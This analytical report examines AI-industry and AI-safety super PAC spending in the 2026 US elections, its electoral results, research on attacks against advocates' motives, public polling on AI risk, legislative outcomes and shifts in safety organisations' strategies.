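Almost all of the network's spending against candidates targeted Bores. In a July snapshot, Citation Needed counted $8 million spent against Democrats and nothing against Republicans. Spending against Bores alone accounts for about $8 million.

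Public First and Leading the Future spent $21.3 million for and against Bores, according to Sledge's count of FEC records, and roughly $13 million of that supported him. Public First had spent $20.8 million on all its candidates by July, so nearly two-thirds of its spending went to supporting Bores. Sataua gives a slightly higher total, with about $15 million from Public First and more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future. Outside groups spent more than $40 million in total, which made this the most expensive House primary of the cycle.

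Both networks' advertisements in New York, Texas and North Carolina rarely mentioned AI and concentrated on subjects such as immigration and health care, according to a February summary by Political Bytes (2026). In New York, Leading the Future attacked Bores over his former job at Palantir, whose software the immigration agency ICE uses, although the network's donors include one of Palantir's founders. Bores said he had left the company over that work, and his campaign sent a cease-and-desist letter calling the advertisements false and defamatory.

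In Texas, the network also appealed to Republican voters. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that American Mission spent about $372,000 on an advertisement that called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". The advertisement did not mention AI, but it did refer to technology investment that would help to "defeat China".

Bores lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* says his defeat may have been Leading the Future's highest-profile achievement. But the result doesn't show that the network's money caused his defeat.

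Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing Bores, but Public First spent more supporting him, so the difference between their spending doesn't explain his defeat. Negative advertising might work better than praise. Other possible influences include Lasher's past work for the district's retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and the nearly $20 million that other groups spent on the race. The final vote counts can't isolate the effect of Leading the Future's advertisements. Researchers would need to compare similar voters who had and hadn't seen them.

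The voters chose Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and later called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Leading the Future hadn't celebrated the result because "they know they were not responsible for it" (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). Calvin opposed the group and was guessing at its thinking, but its silence was strange if it wanted the result to warn other legislators.

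Any deterrent effect on other legislators is harder to measure than Bores's defeat. If a legislator in another state quietly dropped a bill after watching the race, there may be no record of it. Some clearly weren't deterred. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, attacked AI super PAC money in his campaign for the state Senate and won. Bores said the spending had raised the profile of AI as an issue. It also provoked employees at OpenAI and Anthropic to give money to the other side.

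### What the networks spent in 2026

The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, according to Sledge. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* cites TechCrunch's figure of $27.4 million for Leading the Future, which would leave about $23 million for Public First. Both then spent much less on the general election. Leading the Future had put $7.4 million into general-election races by 26 October, and Public First had spent $1.1 million. Leading the Future's latest report showed $34 million still in its accounts.

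| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Primaries | $27.4 million | About $23 million |
| General election, to 26 October | $7.4 million | $1.1 million |
| Highest reported total | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races undecided | 10 |
| Share elected | 85% | 59% |

The spending rows don't add up to the highest totals. NDTV Profit is the source for those totals and for the win counts. Its totals may include state races and nonprofit spending that aren't in the federal figures. It is also easy to count the same money twice. Libnanews found that Leading the Future's main committee had paid out $52 million, of which $47 million went to other committees that could then spend it on advertisements.

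Using a separate tracker of FEC filings, Gage (2026) found in *The AI Factions* that industry-friendly AI super PACs had spent $27.9 million by 6 November, compared with $44.4 million for safety groups and their populist allies. Both totals were far below the crypto industry's $166 million.

### Win rates after allowing for safe seats

Leading the Future backed many candidates who would almost certainly have won without help, so its 85% success rate, compared with Public First's 59%, doesn't show that its spending was more effective. If, hypothetically, 40 of its 48 candidates were in safe seats and 39 of those won, its 41 victories would include only two of the eight races where spending had much chance of changing the result.

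Using independent race ratings, Sledge found in an analysis for The Intercept that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Of Leading the Future's general-election spending, 31% had gone to contested races, or about $2.3 million, all of it in support of Darline Graham, the Republican senator from South Carolina. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, but anyone can check its figures against the federal records.

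Graham lost after American Mission and Building the Future spent a combined $4.8 million supporting her. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, used that support to call her "Data Center Darline". Two other Republicans whom Leading the Future backed in competitive House races, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, also lost. Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat who was also backed, held his seat. The backed candidates won one of these four close contests, compared with an overall win rate of 85%.

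But these four races don't show that the money was useless or harmful, because all three losers were Republicans in a terrible year for their party. Democrats ended up with at least 54 Senate seats and 228 House seats, according to The American Conservative's *Dems Score Stunning Midterm Wins*. The same swing hurt the Republicans Public First backed. In Moskowitz's district, Public First spent about $857,000 on his Republican challenger, Scott Singer, more than three times what Sataua found Leading the Future had spent on Moskowitz. Singer lost to the industry's candidate by five points, and party probably mattered more in that race than either network's money.

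Accounting for safe seats in November also leaves out the primaries. In a district that always elects Republicans, the Republican primary effectively decides who wins the seat, so a group that spends money there can run a real risk of losing even though the general election is safe. Before the primaries had finished, CNBC reported that 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won theirs, one had lost and two results were pending. Every Public First candidate except Bores had won. Some candidates were already favourites; Trump had endorsed Flint, for example. Money more plausibly affected Foushee's narrow victory over a progressive challenger, because a small change in votes could have reversed the result.

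Newer groups on the safety side copied the strategy of punishing opponents. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC backed by technology workers, and another, Tomorrow Together, spent against 11 candidates between them, and Gage reports that all 11 lost. The swing to the Democrats could explain many of those results, including Flint's, but not the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California whom Guardrails Alliance spent more than $1 million opposing.

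Guardrails Alliance also commissioned a poll of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. About three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC had helped the campaign. People may exaggerate how much this would affect their vote, and many never learn who paid for an advertisement. Still, open support could hurt a candidate in a close race if even a few voters reacted this way. Sledge's sources thought the networks had withdrawn from contested races partly because the public had turned against AI.

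Supporting candidates who are likely to win anyway may still be useful. They will be in office next year, and a donor who helped them may find it easier to get a meeting. Blocking a bill also takes fewer allies than passing one. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, pointed out after the election that AI regulation would need 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 reliable opponents could stop it.

However, backing a winning candidate does not guarantee that they will side with Leading the Future's donors on AI regulation. The group spent $200,000 on Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, and its top beneficiaries included Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who wants federal guardrails. In Florida, it spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor but had supported the state AI regulations that its donors oppose.

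## What the attacks changed in opinion, law and the organisations

Leading the Future spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2026 elections, but accusing safety organisations of bad motives costs almost nothing. Experiments by psychologists and political scientists suggest that such accusations can work, though the experiments tested similar attacks, usually on scientists and sometimes on campaign groups.

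### Experiments on attacking motives

In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (Barnes, Johnston and colleagues, 2018), 439 American college students and then 199 other adults rated scientific claims on a six-point scale. One claim, attributed to a Dr Martinez, was that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Some participants also read that his study had no control group, others that the powder's maker had paid him as a consultant for over eight years, and others that his colleagues thought him sloppy. The table shows how far each criticism lowered the average rating, given as Cohen's *d*, which is the drop divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

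| Criticism | Students | Other adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a flaw | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| The scientist faked data in this study | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| The scientist faked data in an earlier study | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| The scientist had a financial conflict of interest | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| The scientist's degree came from a weak university | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Colleagues thought the scientist sloppy | 0.11 | 0.08 |

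A conflict of interest did about as much damage as a flaw in the research, while insults to the scientist's competence did almost none. These results suggest that accusing Anthropic of frightening people for profit would work much better than calling Dario Amodei weird.

The experiment favoured the attacker, though. Barnes and colleagues invented some claims and chose others that participants wouldn't know, so nobody had an opinion to defend. Dr Martinez also had no chance to reply. By September 2026, Americans had heard about AI from many sources, and the accused were responding.

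People seem to scrutinise a critic's interests less than those of the person being criticised. In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (2025), van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues showed three Australian samples of 105 to 110 people short news stories in which someone disputed a scientist's claim. Students trusted the scientist slightly more when the critic had a vested interest (6.32 out of 10, against 6.05), but the two non-student samples largely ignored it. An audience might therefore trust Anthropic less for selling AI without trusting David Sacks less for investing in it. The comparison is loose, because Barnes and colleagues stated the conflict in a separate sentence, while the Australian study only implied it through the critic's affiliation. All three samples gave less weight to critics who worked in a different field from the scientist,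 so a computer scientist such as Andrew Ng may do more harm to a safety organisation than an investor.

Attacks by politicians have had weaker effects. In *How Politicians’ Attacks on Science Communication Influence Public Perceptions*, Egelhofer (2023) showed 548 Austrians the Twitter page of a fictional politician. In one version, the politician wrote that it was "hardly news that scientists lie". Only people with strongly anti-elitist attitudes believed the research less afterwards, and they also found the politician more trustworthy and authentic. She warns that her sample was small for comparing such subgroups.

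Campaign groups may be less vulnerable to attacks than scientists. In *How interest groups influence public opinion*, Dür (2018) asked 6,826 people in France, Germany and Britain about a proposed trade deal between the EU and the United States. Some read an argument from Greenpeace, and others read the same argument from unnamed "opponents". The argument affected their views, but its source did not, even though a later question showed that they had noticed the source. In a two-country experiment on climate policy, the political scientist Heike Klüver and her colleagues similarly found that messages worked no differently when they came from an interest group than when no group was named.

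Neither experiment included an attack on the group. But if people judge an argument without much regard for who makes it, discrediting Encode should do little harm to the case for protecting whistleblowers. Discrediting METR could do more harm, because most readers can't check its findings and have to decide whether to trust it.

Dür found one exception in a second experiment, where Germans and Spaniards supported the Paris climate agreement less after reading that environmental groups opposed it than after reading that companies did. The source mattered when its position was surprising, so an AI company may be more persuasive when it calls its own product dangerous.

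Exposing a fake campaign can reduce trust in honest ones. In the two experiments in *Poisoning the Well*, participants trusted advocacy groups in general less after learning that a local one was secretly a front for a corporation or a think tank. The exposure of fake reporters at the site The Wire by Acutus may therefore have reduced trust in Encode too, even though Encode was one of the site's targets.

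Credible accusations of foreign interference also reduced support for protest movements in the United States and Canada, according to Chow and Levin's *Muddying the Waters*. But people who lose sympathy for a group don't necessarily want the government to restrict it. The Loop's *When civil society repression looks like ordinary administration* describes experiments in 2026 with about 5,200 people in Türkiye, Hungary and Slovakia, in which foreign funding did little to make restrictions more acceptable.

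Official criticism can put off donors as well. Chaudhry, Dotson and Heiss (2025) found that Americans likely to donate were less willing to support nonprofits abroad after learning that the host government had criticised or restricted them, though transparent finances protected a group from this effect. The few rich people who fund most AI safety work know the field well and may not be influenced by the Defense Department's posts. An organisation trying to attract ordinary donors has more reason to publish its accounts.

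### Polls before and after September 2026

The best-known figure comes from a Politico poll, for which the London research firm Public First (not the American super PAC network of the same name) questioned 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, for a total of 63%.

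Other pollsters worded their questions differently. Quinnipiac University Poll, in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked about concern that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival, which is easier to accept. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an AP-NORC survey about the speed of development. David Shor's figures appear in a post by Mowshowitz.

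| Pollster and date | Question, paraphrased | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Politico, 13–15 September | How great is the risk that AI destroys humanity? | 63% at least moderate |
| Shor, mid-September | How likely is it that AI could threaten humanity's survival? | 64% very or somewhat likely |
| Quinnipiac, published 30 September | How concerned are you that future AI could potentially threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
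| Quinnipiac, published 30 September | Will AI do more harm or more good in your daily life? | 53% harm, 34% good |
| AP-NORC, published 8 October | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or about right? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |

Forlini wrote on 23 September that anti-AI feeling seemed to have grown since the administration began attacking EA, and cited the 63% figure from Politico's poll. The poll can't show that, because few respondents can have heard much of the campaign by the time they were interviewed. Interviewing began on 13 September, the day before Trump called the danger a hoax, and ended on the day Emil Michael went on Fox News and blamed EA.

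*AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering* (2026), a column on the conservative site PJ Media, makes a different mistake. It compares the 63% with a December 2025 poll in which Americans were evenly divided about data centres, and calls the difference a "sea change". Someone can welcome data centres and still fear extinction, or the reverse, so the earlier poll cannot serve as a baseline for the later one.

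Quinnipiac asked in both March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in daily life. The results were "little changed", although the Hugging Face break-in, Jacob Coxon's resignation, Amodei's essay and the attacks on EA all came in between. The question is about daily life, so fear of extinction might still have risen.

Attention to AI rose sharply. In the week after Coxon resigned, Shor measured an increase as large as the whole previous year's, which brought the issue roughly level with crime. The break-in happened during that previous year, so it can't alone have had as large an effect as the events of that week. But that week also included Amodei's essay and Trump's first replies, and the break-in may have made people readier to believe Coxon. Nobody can tell from the polls how much each of these contributed to the increase.

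A pollster could isolate the attacks' effect by showing the Defense Department's "Americanism, not effective altruism" picture to a random half of respondents and comparing their answers with the other half's. The existing polls show only that the attacks did not quickly make the public calm about AI.

Politico also polled people on the accusation that AI executives' warnings are a marketing strategy. According to Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, 26% of respondents held this view, while about half thought the executives sincerely believed their warnings. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

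In the same poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Someone who thinks Amodei is lying to make money has good reason to want an outsider to test his models. Attacks on Anthropic's motives may therefore reduce trust in the company and also increase support for the rules its critics oppose.

### Whether the accusations affected legislation

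In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into a large budget bill. Woolf reports in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that opposition grew only after the House had passed the bill. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, complained that the ban would undo a new law protecting children, and that her legislature would not meet again for two years. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and 16 other governors said they supported Trump's plans for American dominance in AI but not a provision that took away states' power to protect their citizens.

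Senator Ted Cruz, who strongly backed the ban, negotiated a five-year version with fellow senator Marsha Blackburn. The deal collapsed after Steve Bannon and others complained to her office. She then co-sponsored an amendment to remove the ban, which the Senate passed by 99 votes to 1. The margin exaggerates the opposition. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which had opposed the ban, said that everyone "sort of realised that the votes weren't there", so the ban's supporters had little reason to go on record for it.

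According to Woolf, the winning arguments were about children and states' rights. Accusing safety groups of hidden funding would not have answered either. Sacks later brought up the episode when he criticised Anthropic for opposing the ban.

His best-known accusation also came too late to affect SB 53, which Governor Newsom had signed the previous month. OpenAI questioned Encode's funding earlier, but mostly in subpoenas rather than in the public debate. The accusations probably mattered more in 2024, when critics of SB 1047 cited regulatory capture and Dan Hendrycks's shares before Newsom vetoed it. But Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed that bill, so it is hard to say how much the accusations contributed to the veto.

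New York's RAISE Act was a clearer defeat for the accusers. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, two months after Sacks blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy".

The complaint about a frenzy was also an argument for federal preemption, on which Sacks's side had some success. Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws the same month, while Sacks was still czar, but by late November 2026 Congress had not passed a preemption statute.

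On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, signed a White House accord, which AP described as a promise by the industry to police itself. It covers internal controls and an outside auditor, but it is voluntary, so opponents of regulation avoided binding rules for now. But two weeks after the Defense Department attacked EA, the White House endorsed outside checks on AI companies, one of the main things Amodei had called for.

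METR also kept its access to Congress. Within weeks of Coxon's resignation, its president, Chris Painter, testified at a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents, along with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. An observer quoted by Mowshowitz thought every senator there wanted new legislation and stricter liability for developers. One senator asked whether to ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. But the observer sympathises with the safety movement, and senators who attend such a hearing may be more worried about AI than their colleagues.

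### Hawley and Bannon against Sacks

Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, a conservative Republican, brought a slide about the Hugging Face break-in to that hearing. He had been one of the first to oppose the ban on state laws. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants AI safeguards, remembers him saying that they had to "burn this proposal to the ground".

In 2025 Woolf described two camps among Trump's supporters. One favoured technology companies and included Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, Peter Thiel and Cruz. The other distrusted those companies and included Bannon, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson. The camps have shifted since, as Musk broadly supported Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026.

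The populists' reasons have little to do with EA, so a memo about shrimp welfare gives them no reason to change their minds. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast, calls building something greater than the human mind one of "the most blasphemous endeavors". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, says many evangelicals believe that God gave humans a special place on Earth and nothing should supersede them. Others worry about children or jobs.

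On 15 September, the day of Michael's interview, Bannon and Bernie Sanders headlined the Pro-Human Assembly, a forum in Washington, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. The attack on EA as a rich, globalist clique seems designed for Bannon's audience, and Egelhofer's results suggest that anti-elitists are most likely to accept it. But they also have reason to distrust Sacks, a wealthy technology investor.

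In the Politico poll, 44% of Trump's voters favoured pausing AI development and 40% favoured continuing it. Harris's voters favoured a pause by 58% to 28%. In the later AP-NORC poll, about half of Republicans and three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast.

Trump's attacks may yet widen this gap. In Georgia, where the government has spent years denouncing nonprofits, Fabos, a researcher at CRRC Georgia, found that supporters of the ruling party had come to trust them less, while people who trusted opposition media had come to trust them more. This finding is a correlation. The two American polls asked different questions, so they can't show whether Republicans have started to follow Trump.

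PJ Media's columnist accepts that the public is against him. He quotes Edmund Burke's view that a representative owes voters his judgement, and he praises Trump's "hoax" remark as leadership. This defence of ignoring the polls is coherent, but it depends on Trump being right about the danger.

### How safety organisations changed course

Some people in the movement had criticised it in similar terms long before September 2026. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, from spring 2026, describes a survey from two years earlier in which 17 AI safety experts named the movement's biggest mistakes. They mainly complained that it was too theoretical and too insular. Richard Ngo, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, thought it relied too much on fundraising and back-room deals. He said outsiders find it hard to trust the stated motives of people whose actions look the same as "deliberate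 power-seeking".

Ngo's description of how things look is close to what Sacks says about Anthropic, though Ngo didn't claim to know anyone's motives. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, compared the situation to people worried about climate change founding the three biggest oil companies.

Transformer argues that the movement's habit of working quietly with officials made it look secretive and left the public debate to lobbyists and populists. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had long treated mass persuasion as a distraction, turned to the public. They met Sanders in February 2026, and in March Soares spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's office. The protest drew a couple of hundred people at most, but in September he told the magazine Intelligencer that a meeting with one member of Congress had grown to about six members, who asked questions such as "How much time do we have?"

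Other campaigners want to talk less about extinction. In a 2025 poll by Seismic, extinction ranked last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that protests about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres will attract far more people. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told AP that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks, so a campaign about jobs might interest him sooner than one about superintelligence.

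The commentator Anton Leicht opposes building a mass movement. He fears that it would drop the issue of extinction to please everyone, and that it could damage the AI safety movement's best assets, its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation. The Center for AI Safety encountered the second problem when it hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to lead its public engagement. It parted ways with him just over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the wording.

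Some groups now prefer to talk about security rather than safety, because it appeals more to Republicans. Steinhauser's organisation has "Secure AI" in its name, and the title of the Senate hearing referred to securing the homeland against AI agents. Leicht doubts that a new label will fool anyone. He imagines a head of AI security testifying to Congress who looks very like the head of AI safety who used to testify, and says this person needs a better explanation than "security sounds great to Republicans". If a group changes only its vocabulary, it will strengthen the case of critics who accuse it of hiding its real aims.

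Most of these changes began before the attacks of September 2026, and Transformer attributes them mainly to the failure of the quiet approach. Some people kept talking about extinction, which was the subject of Coxon's resignation thread. Pressure from opponents doesn't seem to have silenced the best-known groups. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, one of the seven nonprofits that OpenAI subpoenaed, has since sued the company over the Hugging Face break-in.

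Broadening the coalition to include truck drivers and evangelicals makes it harder to dismiss the movement as a small circle of effective altruists. It does not answer Filan's criticism, because people who said AI might be catastrophic still founded some of the companies that lead the race to build it.
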